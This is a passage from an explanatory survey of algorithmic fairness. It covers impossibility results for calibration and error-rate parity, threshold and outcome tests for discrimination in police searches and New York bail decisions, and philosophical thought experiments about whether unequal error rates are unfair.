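They applied their method to the Broward County scores with a cutoff of 0.54 and eliminated the racial gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. In a lending simulation, they used survey answers to predict who would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. The most accurate scores approved 79.5% of the more educated people who could pay and 66.1% of the less educated ones. Their method approved 72.7% of each group and raised the lender's loss by about 3%. Leaving sensitive features out of the data,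 a common alternative, approved only 60.3% and 51.8% of the two groups, and the lender's loss was 14% higher than with the most accurate scores.

With this combination, flags still have different predictive values in the two groups, and some scores have to be randomized. The scores are also designed around a known cutoff or a narrow range of cutoffs, so a judge who is much stricter than expected could bring back the error gap.

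### Weaker forms of calibration

Another approach is to replace calibration with a weaker requirement. The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking as a requirement of fairness. It requires only that the difference between a group's average score and its base rate be the same in every group, so scores that are ten points too high for everyone could satisfy it.

Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that this is still too much to combine with balance. In the notation used above, the difference between a group's average score and its base rate is

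px + (1 − p)y − p = y − p(y + 1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the two sides can be equal only when y + 1 − x = 0, which again means perfect prediction.

Stewart and colleagues say that the conflict persists if one compares the ratio of average score to base rate instead of the difference. They omit the proof, and the claim has an exception. Suppose a test flags half of the positives and no negatives in each group. In the running example, it flags 250 of the 500 positives in group 0 and 100 of the 200 in group 1. The selection rates are 25% and 10%, which is half the base rate in both groups, and the error rates are equal even though the test is imperfect. The ratio version conflicts with balance only when some negatives have scores above zero.

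Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration further to a condition they call Spanning, which requires a group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores its members receive, inclusive. This rules out a tool that gives everyone in a group a score above 0.25 when only 25% of them are positive. Spanning is compatible with error-rate parity. Their simplest example has two groups of three people, one with a single positive and the other with two. Every positive scores 2/3 and every negative 1/3, so positives have the same average score in both groups, as do negatives. The base rates of 1/3 and 2/3 also fall within the range of scores.

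The example is a weaker exception to the impossibility theorems than it looks, because a cutoff of one half would classify everyone correctly. Nielsen and Stewart give another example that does include errors, but it uses yes-or-no flags. Spanning requires very little of flags, since any group with both flagged and unflagged people satisfies it.

They present Spanning as one necessary condition among others. In response to the worry about gaming, they argue that nobody can guarantee both Spanning and equal error rates without knowing who is positive. That is true of an exact guarantee in a small population, but in a large one, a lottery that flags 30% of each group would meet Spanning and come very close to equal error rates. Spanning is so weak that it is easy to satisfy alongside equal error rates, and satisfying both offers little protection.

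### What happened when developers forced parity

The theorems show which combinations of fairness criteria are possible, but not what happens when someone imposes a criterion on a real model. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, published in September 2026, tested this in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, income, law school, two kinds of lending, health care, education and a benchmark collection. Two evaluations used the same law school data. The paper used a standard software tool that leaves the trained model unchanged and chooses a separate cutoff for each group.

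The study measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates. Among 14 combinations of model and dataset that started with a gap above 20 points, forcing demographic parity narrowed the gap in nine and widened it in five. Among four that started below 5 points, forcing parity widened the gap in three, though only by 0.1 to 2.2 points.

Four of the five failures at the high end came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A single person's selection rate can only be 0% or 100%, so a group of one is likely to set one end of the range. For one COMPAS model, the selection gap appeared to grow from 54.5 points to 71.4 after the correction. Among groups with at least 30 people in the test data, it fell from 38.5 to 18.7. Another model's error-rate gap before any correction was 100 points with the tiny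 groups and 29.6 without them. The fifth failure reversed when the tool set its cutoffs using data the model had not been trained on.

Success on the metric could also hide a large change in how the model treated everyone. In data from the lender Lending Club, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest, though actual defaults were only 1.4 times as common. The correction brought the ratio to almost exactly one but also raised the share of borrowers flagged as likely defaulters from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, twice the actual default rate.

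The fairness constraint may not have caused all of that increase, because the tool also switched the model's goal from ordinary accuracy to balanced accuracy, which gives positives and negatives equal weight however rare the positives are. The study did not test that switch separately, so its figures for the accuracy lost to parity may also include the switch's effect. On the law school data, those losses ranged from 1 to 16 percentage points depending on the model, for nearly the same reduction in the gap.

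### The objection that the theorems concern isolated decisions

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the theorems look like limits on justice only because researchers study each decision in isolation. A perfect risk assessment would satisfy both separation and sufficiency. But if courts used it to decide who waits for trial in jail, they would still detain a larger share of Black defendants, because past and present discrimination has left more Black people in circumstances that lead to crime. The decisions would look fair because the assessment passed both tests, yet they would punish people for the effects of that discrimination.

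Green recommends changing what happens before and after the decision. Governments can reduce the social inequalities that make base rates differ, and they can reduce the harm that follows from a bad score. In college admissions, that would mean narrowing racial gaps in schooling and making a comfortable life less dependent on a degree.

This is a good argument against treating the choice of a metric as a social policy, but it does not refute the theorems. Green accepts that nobody can satisfy every mathematical definition of fairness at once when making decisions about individuals in an unequal society. Kleinberg and colleagues state that the conflict disappears once base rates are equal, and the upstream reforms work through this exception.

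The downstream reforms make differences in the metrics matter less without changing the metrics themselves. In Chouldechova's penalty example, cutting the difference between the harshest and mildest penalties from 12 months to three would reduce the extra time that Black defendants who did not reoffend serve to under three weeks, but the gap in false positive rates would stay the same. At least one of the court's error rates or predictive values would still differ by race.

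## Police searches and bail decisions: testing whether groups face the same standard

When base rates differ, the impossibility theorems guarantee a gap on some metric, so a gap alone does not show that the decision maker applied a double standard, meaning a different threshold for each group. For example, a police officer with a double standard might search a Black driver when the chance of finding drugs is 20%, but not a white driver when the chance is the same. Nobody records the threshold an officer had in mind, so researchers have to infer it from the officer's decisions and their results.

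### Why population shares make a poor benchmark

The simplest test compares a group's share of police searches with its share of the population. If a group makes up 20% of a city's residents but 35% of the drivers whom police search, officers may be searching its members on weaker grounds. But its members may instead drive more, drive more often where police patrol, or carry contraband more often, and the census doesn't measure any of these.

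*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) reviews attempts to find a better comparison population, including licensed drivers, drivers not at fault in two-car crashes, and drivers stopped because of radar or cameras. These populations come closer to the people police could have stopped, but researchers can't use them to determine how many drivers in each group were carrying contraband, which is the base rate that matters for a search.

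Researchers can avoid part of the problem by starting from recorded stops and examining whom police then searched. But police also choose whom to stop, so stopped drivers from two groups may not be comparable. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) illustrates this with data on police use of force, which initially suggested discrimination against minority civilians. A slight hidden bias in whom officers encountered (1.06 on a scale where 1 means none) would be enough to explain the disparity, even if officers did not discriminate in their stops.

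### The outcome test and infra-marginality

The economist Gary Becker proposed examining the outcomes of decisions rather than their frequency. He argued that if lenders apply one standard, minority borrowers should repay their loans at the same rate as white borrowers, even if minority applicants are less creditworthy overall. A higher repayment rate among minority borrowers would suggest that lenders approve only exceptionally qualified minority applicants.

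For police searches, this outcome test compares hit rates, the share of searches that find contraband. A lower hit rate in one group suggests that police search its members on weaker suspicion. The hit rate is the positive predictive value of a search, so this is the same kind of comparison that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. The test does not require an estimate of each group's share of drivers on the road.

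Becker's reasoning works for drivers at the threshold, whom the officer only just decided to search. But police records give an average over everyone searched, including people far above the threshold. This problem, called infra-marginality, can make the outcome test indicate bias where there is none or miss bias that exists.

Suppose police search every driver who has at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. Drivers in group A have a risk of either 1% or 50%, and drivers in group B have a risk of either 1% or 20%. Police search only the higher-risk drivers in each group, so the hit rates are 50% for group A and 20% for group B. The outcome test suggests discrimination against group B, although police applied the same threshold to everyone.

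Suppose officers search group A drivers only if their risk is at least 40%, and every one they search has a risk of exactly 40%. They search group B drivers if their risk is at least 10%. Of the group B drivers they search, two-fifths have a 10% risk and three-fifths have a 60% risk, so the hit rate is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 60% = 40%. The hit rates match, but officers would search a group B driver with a 10% risk and not a group A driver with a 30% risk.

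Even together, search rates and hit rates may not show which group faces the lower search threshold. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two situations in which police search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. The threshold for red drivers is 30% in both situations. In the first, the threshold for blue drivers is 35%, so red drivers face the lower threshold, as both rates suggest. In the second, it is 25%, so blue drivers face the lower threshold. The rates are the same in both situations because blue drivers' risks are more spread out in the second, which makes it easier for police to tell who is carrying contraband.

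The same problem affects audits of online platforms. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a paper on LinkedIn, explains that the average performance of an employer's hires from two groups does not show whether the employer held both groups to the same standard.

### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues address this problem by estimating the thresholds themselves. Their threshold test uses four facts about each stop: the driver's race, the police department, whether the officer searched, and whether a search found contraband. They use these facts to estimate how risk varies among stopped drivers of each race in each department, and the level of risk at which officers there begin to search drivers of that race.

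The test rests on a simple model of a traffic stop:

1. The officer considers everything visible at the stop and arrives at a probability that the driver has contraband. The model treats this probability as a random draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. One parameter sets the average risk and another sets how spread out the risks are.
2. The officer searches if the probability reaches the department's threshold for drivers of that race.
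3. A search finds contraband with exactly that probability.

Any choice of threshold, and of the average and spread of drivers' risk, implies a search rate and a hit rate. The search rate is the share of drivers above the threshold, and the hit rate is the average risk of those drivers. A computer finds the combinations of values that best fit the recorded rates, along with a range of uncertainty.

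Each race in each department has three unknowns but only two recorded rates, so 100 departments and four racial groups give 1,200 unknowns and 800 rates. Simoiu and colleagues assume that average risk combines a race effect that is the same in every department with a department effect that is the same for every race. They make the same assumption about the spread of risk, which leaves 606 unknowns. With only two racial groups, the same assumptions would leave 402 unknowns and 400 rates, so even the comparison between Black and white drivers relies on data about other groups. The model also pulls estimates for departments with few stops toward the statewide pattern.

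They applied the test to 4.5 million stops that North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments made from 2009 to 2014:

| Driver's race | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

The hit rates for Black and white drivers differ by only three points, but the estimated search threshold for Black drivers is less than half the threshold for white drivers. On these estimates, police would typically search a Black driver who had a 10% chance of carrying contraband, but not a white driver with the same chance. The outcome test suggests discrimination against Asian drivers because their hit rate is six points below that of white drivers, but the estimated thresholds for the two groups are close and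 their intervals overlap.

The tests disagree most clearly in Raleigh. Police there searched 4% of stopped Black drivers and 2% of stopped white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. By the outcome test, the police discriminated against white drivers. The threshold test gives a lower search threshold for Black drivers (6%) than for white drivers (9%) because, by its estimates, more Black drivers were easy to recognize as having a high risk of carrying contraband.

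Simoiu and colleagues offer some evidence for this. In Raleigh, searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common per stop for Black drivers, and about half of such searches succeed. Part of that difference reflects the higher overall search rate for Black drivers. As a share of all searches, these were only about one and a half times as common. The explanation is plausible, but it does not confirm the estimated thresholds.

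The statewide pattern held up under several checks. Thresholds were lower for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers in every year, at every time of day, and for every age group and both sexes. When Simoiu and colleagues replaced race with the day of the week or the season, they found only small differences in thresholds, as expected if the test does not detect discrimination where there is none. When they included only searches based on probable cause, a higher legal standard, and excluded searches that may have happened because the driver was on probation, the thresholds rose to 40% for white drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers.

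A lower threshold can have causes other than prejudice. Officers might search more readily when they suspect cocaine than when they suspect marijuana, and the data do not record what they suspected. They might also do so in heavily policed neighborhoods, where a search takes less time. And if officers overestimate the risk that Black drivers pose, the mistake appears in the model as a lower threshold, because the threshold is measured by the driver's actual risk and not the officer's belief.

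### How much depends on the model

Goel later criticized the threshold test in a paper with Gaebler, *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024). They say that the test's estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine them. They propose combining search rates and hit rates without assuming a particular distribution of risk.

If police search group B more often than group A but find contraband on its members less often, they must be applying a lower threshold of suspicion to group B. An analyst can conclude this without knowing the base rates. If group B has the lower base rate, a shared threshold would lead police to search it less often than group A. If group B has the higher base rate, a shared threshold would lead searches of its members to find contraband more often. Either case contradicts the observed pattern.

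The argument requires group B's share of the people at each level of risk to move in only one direction as risk rises. The misleading example with red and blue drivers breaks this condition because blue drivers are overrepresented at both the lowest and the highest risks. Gaebler and Goel estimated risks in data on lending, law students, COMPAS and police stops, and found that the condition held approximately in all of them. In simulations based on those data, the combined test was almost always right when it indicated discrimination, while hit rates alone often indicated discrimination against the group that officials had favored.

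Comparing search rates and hit rates is inconclusive when the group searched at a higher rate also has the higher hit rate, as in Raleigh. In the North Carolina data, both rates pointed to discrimination against Black drivers in 57 of the 100 departments. The threshold test found a lower threshold for Black drivers in nearly all 100, so its conclusion about roughly 40 of them depends on its stronger assumptions.

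Gaebler and Goel also examined 2.8 million stops that 56 California agencies made in 2022. Both rates suggested a lower standard for searching Black people in 33 agencies and for searching Hispanic people in 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. Hit rates alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to Black people.

Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, found another sign that the threshold test may not cleanly separate risk from thresholds. They compared New York City police stops of pedestrians in daylight and darkness from 2008 to 2012, using times of day that are light in some months and dark in others. Officers have more trouble seeing a person's race in the dark, but the risk that the person is carrying contraband should be much the same. When Yuan and Ye ran the threshold test separately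 on the two sets of stops, it produced sharply different risk distributions for the same racial groups. Changes in police behavior may have shown up in the model as changes in risk, although the people on the street at 6 p.m. may also differ between winter and summer.

Their revised test requires each group's risk distribution to be the same in daylight and darkness, and thresholds to be no higher in darkness. In simulations, it detected more of the biased precincts than the original test but estimated the thresholds less accurately. Applied to New York, it still indicated that police favored white pedestrians.

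One of the new assumptions is poorly supported. Yuan and Ye are wrong to argue that if thresholds fall in the dark, the thresholds for different groups must also move closer together. Thresholds of 50% and 51% could fall to 45% and 26%, which would widen the gap from 1 to 19 percentage points. Their analysis also concerns the decision to stop someone, so they have to use census figures to estimate who was on the street, which brings back the benchmark problem.

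### Bail decisions in New York City

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) studied 595,186 of these decisions by 268 New York City judges from 2008 to 2013. Under the law, judges are meant to release most defendants while limiting pretrial misconduct, defined in the study as missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime. A positive is therefore a defendant who would commit misconduct if released, and a flag is a decision to detain.

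Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, a gap of 7.2 percentage points. Adjusting for the court and time of the hearing reduces the gap to 6.8 points. Measuring how much of it comes from different base rates would require comparing Black and white defendants who would have behaved the same way after release, but nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved.

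This is the selective labels problem, and checking only the people whose outcomes are known does not solve it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a decision rule can show no disparity among the people it accepts and still have one in the whole population. The restricted check cannot test equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates among qualified people, because everyone in the sample was accepted and the rate is therefore 100% in both groups.

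Arnold and colleagues' main insight is that only one number is missing for each group. The court records show how many defendants judges released and how many of those committed misconduct. If we also knew the group's base rate, we could work out how many detained defendants would have committed misconduct. The table does this with the study's figures, for every 1,000 defendants in each group:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
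|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 563 | 464 |
| Released, misconduct | 204 | 231 |
| Detained | 233 | 305 |
| Estimated base rate | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Detained, would have committed misconduct | 142 | 205 |
| Detained, would not have | 91 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 14% | 18% |
| False negative rate | 59% | 53% |

Both error rates favor white defendants. Judges detained a smaller share of the white defendants who would have caused no trouble and released a larger share of those who would have caused trouble.

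Arnold and colleagues estimated each racial group's base rate by comparing judges. If a judge received a random sample of a group's defendants and released them all, the defendants' misconduct rate would equal the group's base rate. No New York judge releases everyone, but some release a large majority. For each group, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the defendants that judge released. More lenient judges tended to see more misconduct because they released riskier people. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of the group's base rate.

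They extended it in three ways:

| Type of trend | White base rate | Black base rate | Release gap at equal misconduct potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Local linear (gives more weight to nearby judges) | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

The last column averages two release gaps, one among defendants who would commit misconduct and one among those who would not, weighted by how common each kind of defendant is overall. The study's main estimate, 4.2 of the 6.8 points (62%), is the lowest. The other 2.6 points come from the difference in base rates.

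The error rates in the table of 1,000 defendants are not adjusted for court and time, but they give a similar split of 4.7 points out of 7.2. Such splits depend on which group is the reference (see the first section), but switching the reference group here changes the result by only about 0.2 points.

### What the bail estimate assumes

The method works only if different judges receive similar defendants. New York assigned judges to shifts on a rotating schedule and brought most defendants to court soon after arrest, so police and lawyers had little chance to choose a judge. Arnold and colleagues found no clear relationship between judges' leniency and the characteristics of the defendants they saw.

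*Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) criticizes research on US asylum judges for assuming that cases are randomly assigned. Some judges may hear more cases of a certain type, such as those involving minors, and judges who served in different years could not have heard the same cases. The bail study largely avoids the second problem by adjusting for the courtroom, shift, weekday, month and year. It must also assume that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people.

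The extrapolation is another possible weak point. Arnold and colleagues tested it on predicted misconduct, which they could calculate for every defendant from the defendant's record and charges. The extrapolated averages were close to the true ones, though the 95% interval for white defendants narrowly missed the true average.

They also calculated how far apart the base rates would have to be for the unequal treatment to disappear. If the white base rate is 34.6%, the Black base rate would have to be 51.6%, a difference of 17 points instead of the estimated 9. Without extrapolating, they used data from judges with a 90% release rate to put the gap between white and Black defendants with equal misconduct potential at 4 to 7 points.

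Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, reanalyzed the New York data without assuming any shape for the trend. They still assumed that judges received similar defendants and affected misconduct only through release. Their range of possible answers was moderately wider than that of the original estimates, and the confidence interval still excluded zero. The finding of a disparity therefore holds without the extrapolation, but the 62% figure depends on it.

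The study also has to measure misconduct correctly, and rearrest is a flawed label, as it was for COMPAS. If police are more likely to arrest Black defendants for the same behavior, the estimated Black base rate is too high, and the study understates the unequal treatment. Arnold and colleagues found a similar disparity when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on policing.

The main comparison leaves out charges and criminal records by design. Including them shrinks the 4.2-point gap by 0.7 points. But if judges treat a charge that is more common among Black defendants as a stronger sign of risk than it is, comparing only people with the same charge would hide the effect of that mistake.

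### Equal thresholds or equal treatment of people with the same outcome

The threshold test measures whether officials act at the same level of risk in both groups. The bail study examines whether people who would actually behave the same way if released are equally likely to go free. When base rates differ, a judge can meet the first standard but not the second.

Suppose a judge knows every defendant's exact risk and detains everyone whose risk is at least 50%. Each group has 1,000 defendants. In group A, 500 have a 60% risk and 500 have a 20% risk. In group B, 200 have a 60% risk and 800 have a 20% risk.

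| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| Detention rate | 50% | 20% |
| Misconduct rate among released defendants | 20% | 20% |
| Share of negatives detained | 33% | 11% |
| Share of positives detained | 75% | 43% |

The judge applies one threshold and makes no mistakes about risk, yet the bail study's method would attribute about 26 points of the 30-point detention gap to unequal treatment of people with the same misconduct potential. Infra-marginality causes this result, and it is also why the 62% figure for New York is not the share of the gap that comes from prejudice or a double standard.

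Arnold and colleagues based their measure on the US legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. They treat misconduct as the legitimate reason for detaining someone, so they compare people with the same potential for misconduct. They add that showing such a disparity would probably be necessary to win a disparate impact case but might not be enough, since a court could ask whether another way of making decisions would work as well with less disparity.

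To find out whether the judges also had different thresholds, Arnold and colleagues modeled how judges perceive risk. They estimate that the white defendants whom judges only just decided to release had a 65% risk of misconduct, compared with 58% for Black defendants at the same point. Judges therefore seem to have required Black defendants to be safer before releasing them. A simple outcome test would suggest the opposite, because 33% of released Black defendants committed misconduct, compared with 27% of released white defendants. The 7.4-point difference between the thresholds has a standard error of 3.8, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the overall disparity, and depends on more assumptions.

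In the model, part of the disparity also comes from statistical discrimination, which occurs when a judge estimates risk accurately and applies the same threshold to every group, but the groups differ in average risk or in how easy their risk is to estimate. A threshold test would not detect this part because the thresholds are equal.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* extends the same method to algorithms that recommend whom to release, where the same problem of missing outcomes arises.

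Removing a disparity between people with the same misconduct potential can require a double standard. In the example, the judge would have to release some group A defendants with a 60% risk while detaining group B defendants with the same risk. Arnold and colleagues simulated race-specific release quotas for New York's judges and found that the quotas could nearly eliminate the disparity. Goel argues instead, in a talk abstract posted under the title *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two talks at Columbia next week)*, that it is often better to treat people with similar risks similarly, even though this usually leaves error rates unequal. Philosophers disagree about whether unequal error rates of this kind are unfair, and infra-marginality is central to their dispute.

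## Coins and thieves: two thought experiments on whether unequal error rates are unfair

Real court data cannot easily show whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. A gap in the data may come with a double standard, biased arrest records and a history of discrimination, and a reader who finds the gap unfair may be reacting to any of these. Philosophers therefore invent cases in which they control every cause of the gap. If a plainly fair procedure fails a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion. Two of these cases, one about coins and one about thieves, led their inventors to opposite views of equalized odds.

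### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines a crowd in which everyone receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into room A or room B, and an algorithm predicts whose coins will land heads.

The algorithm simply reads the labels. The number on the label becomes the person's risk score, and any score above 0.5 becomes a prediction of heads. The algorithm takes no account of rooms, and no other method would predict better on average. Suppose the rooms fill up as follows, and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

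| Room | Label | People | Prediction | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 12 | heads | 9 | 3 |
| A | 0.125 | 8 | tails | 1 | 7 |
| B | 0.6 | 10 | heads | 6 | 4 |
| B | 0.4 | 10 | tails | 4 | 6 |

Ten of the 20 coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. Hedden then checks eleven criteria from the research literature:

| Criterion | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
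| Share of heads at each score (calibration) | equals the score | equals the score |
| Average score of positives | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of negatives | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 88% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
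| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted positives per actual positive | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The label reader satisfies only calibration. Room A's labels are all further from 0.5 than room B's, so its coins are easier to predict, and the rooms' error rates and predictive values differ even though the same threshold applies to both (infra-marginality). This is awkward for both sides of the COMPAS dispute, because the label reader would look biased by ProPublica's error rates and by Northpointe's predictive values.

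Hedden concludes that fairness requires none of the ten failed criteria. Violating one may still be evidence of unfairness, for instance because it suggests that an algorithm relies on group membership. But the violation is not itself unfair, and it does not guarantee that the algorithm is unfair. It does not even count slightly against an algorithm that is fair on balance, because the label reader fails these criteria and is still perfectly fair.

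Hedden's claim covers only predictions, not the decisions people base on them, and only one kind of unfairness, treating individuals worse because of their group. The coin example also gives calibration little support, because the labels are true by stipulation and so calibration could not have failed. Hedden argues for calibration separately, on the grounds that if a score of 0.7 meant different chances in different groups, the algorithm would seem to be treating people differently because of their group.

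### Whether people are like coins

To the objection that the algorithm seems fair only because nothing is at stake in the rooms, Hedden replies that people could be paid according to the predictions about them and their actual results, and the algorithm still wouldn't treat anyone worse because of their room.

The example depends more on luck than it first appears. If a lottery sends 20 of these 40 people to each room, the chance that room A gets exactly this set is about one in 138 billion. Large groups formed by lottery would have almost the same mix of coins, and all ten gaps would almost vanish. The criteria still fail, because one possible counterexample is enough to refute a requirement. But a large gap between large groups is good evidence that something other than chance sorted the people.

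Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi object that people are not coins. Each coin is labeled with its own chance of landing heads, whereas a program like COMPAS infers a person's risk from what other people did. They think criteria such as equal error rates apply only to predictions inferred from other people, so the coin example cannot refute those criteria.

Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, answers with a modified story in which the coins come from factory runs. Every coin in a run has the same bias, and the labels record how earlier coins from that run landed. The algorithm now assesses each coin using the results of other coins, and it still doesn't use the rooms.

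This works because all the coins in a run are alike, whereas people with the same criminal record differ. If a run mixed equal numbers of 30% and 90% coins, a label of 60% would be right on average but wrong about every coin. That would be a reason to object to the labels, but not to say that they treat the rooms unfairly. If the 30% coins tended to end up in one room, there would be reason to say that too, but then calibration would also fail.

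Hedden also concedes that rooms are unlike races. Nobody has been oppressed for being in room A, and the room does not influence how a coin lands. To make the case more realistic, Hedden imagines sorting real people at random into the two rooms and predicting whether they will reoffend or default on a loan. Injustice may have shaped their records, but an algorithm that used those records would not treat them unfairly on the basis of their room. The thought experiment does not show whether the same is true when group membership itself shapes people's records.

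### A student's complaint about a grade

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are no unfairness even when base rates differ. Long's example is a teacher who marks two sections of a course. Some papers deserve an A and the rest a B, and the teacher sometimes gets it wrong:

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
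| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to A papers | 2 | 4 |
| Share of Bs that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that his section made this mistake four times as likely. Long answers that a B has a 20% chance of being wrong in either section, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1. Suppose the teacher had marked section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which 3 were wrong. Its false positive rate, the share of A papers given a B, would be 15%, still far below section 2's 40%. But Filbert should then prefer his own section, because only 20% of its Bs are wrong, compared with 25% in section 1. Long thinks nobody can complain of unfair procedure over a gap in false positive rates that gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group.

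The 20% figure is the chance of error for a paper that has already received a B, but Filbert wants to know why A papers from his section received Bs so often. If the teacher marked without knowing the section, the A papers in section 2 must have been closer to the borderline. Filbert's paper would then have received a B in either section, and Long is right. But the teacher might have known that section 2 was weaker and given its borderline papers a B for that reason. Filbert might then have received an A in section 1, even if 80% of the Bs in each section were correct.

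Long treats which evidence a decision maker may use as a separate question, and could say that the wrong in this version is using the section as evidence. That is a good answer, but it doesn't give calibration an advantage over the false positive rate, because we can't tell from either number how the teacher marked.

Long's other argument concerns what equal false positive rates would require. For Long, fairness depends mainly on the threshold, which should reflect how bad each mistake is. Suppose detaining someone who would not reoffend has a cost of C, and releasing someone who would reoffend has a cost of D. If a person's risk is p, detention has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and release has an expected cost of pD. Detention is therefore better when

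p > C/(C + D)

If a wrongful detention is three times as bad as a wrongful release, the threshold for detention is 75%. Long thinks pretrial detention may well do more harm to Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for them. If the extra harm made a wrongful detention four times as bad as a wrongful release, their threshold would be 80%. This reason for separate thresholds depends on the harm of detention, not on base rates.

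Equalizing false positive rates would require separate risk thresholds for each group, regardless of whether the decision harms or benefits people. Long imagines a government that gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. To equalize the rates, it would have to set a higher threshold for Black people, who have the higher base rate. It would then refuse some of them money that it gives to white people with the same risk, which few people would call fairer.

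Some defenders of equal error rates think of them as equal chances. If 150 people qualify for a trip and 30 have to stay behind, a fair lottery gives each of them a 20% chance of missing out. The philosopher Sune Holm has argued that people with equal claims to a good, such as defendants who will not reoffend, should have equal chances of getting it. Long replies that the organizers of a lottery know who qualifies, while a court does not know who will reoffend.

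Castro and Loi point out in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that Holm's argument has a gap, because a group's error rate is not the chance of error that any member faces. A program that always gives the same output for the same file will either flag a particular person or not. Error rates can also be equal for men and women, and for Black and white people, but much higher for Black women.

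### Putting calibration to the same test

Hedden and Long both favor calibration because it makes a score mean the same thing in every group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that it does not, because everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, eight equally large groups all receive a score of 8 out of 10, and the table gives the share of each that turns out positive:

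| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, since Black people, white people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds all average 80%. It is not calibrated by sex, because men average 92.5% and women 67.5%. Emily is white, female and 20. Her score means an 80% chance if we think of her as white, 67.5% if we think of her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. We can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right class to put her in, and nobody has shown that it is.

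Hu is right that calibration can't guarantee the meaning of an individual's score. But calibration by race does remove one incentive to treat people differently, because a judge who knows only the score and the defendant's race gains nothing by considering race. In Hu's example, a judge would have that incentive with regard to sex. Hu thinks assurances about group averages offer little comfort to the people being scored, but leaves open whether calibration has some other link to fairness.

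Calibration is also easy to satisfy in bad faith. Benjamin Eva describes a bank that sets out to exclude Black applicants by scoring everyone on zip code alone. If Black and white residents of each zip code default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race, and the bank still succeeds in excluding Black applicants.

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the answer depends on who uses the score and for what. They equate unfairness with a type of discrimination that leaves one social group worse off than another. In one of their cases, Ann and Bob use a service that estimates how likely they are to enjoy a film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If the true chance that they will like it is p, watching is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch when p is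 above one half. The service gives women accurate scores and men inaccurate ones, so Bob watches films he dislikes and misses films he would enjoy.

Equal error rates would not protect Bob. Suppose the service wrongly recommends films to men and women equally often, but those women have a 40% chance of enjoying the film and those men only a 10% chance. By the formula, a woman loses 0.2 on average from each wrong recommendation, and a man loses 0.8.

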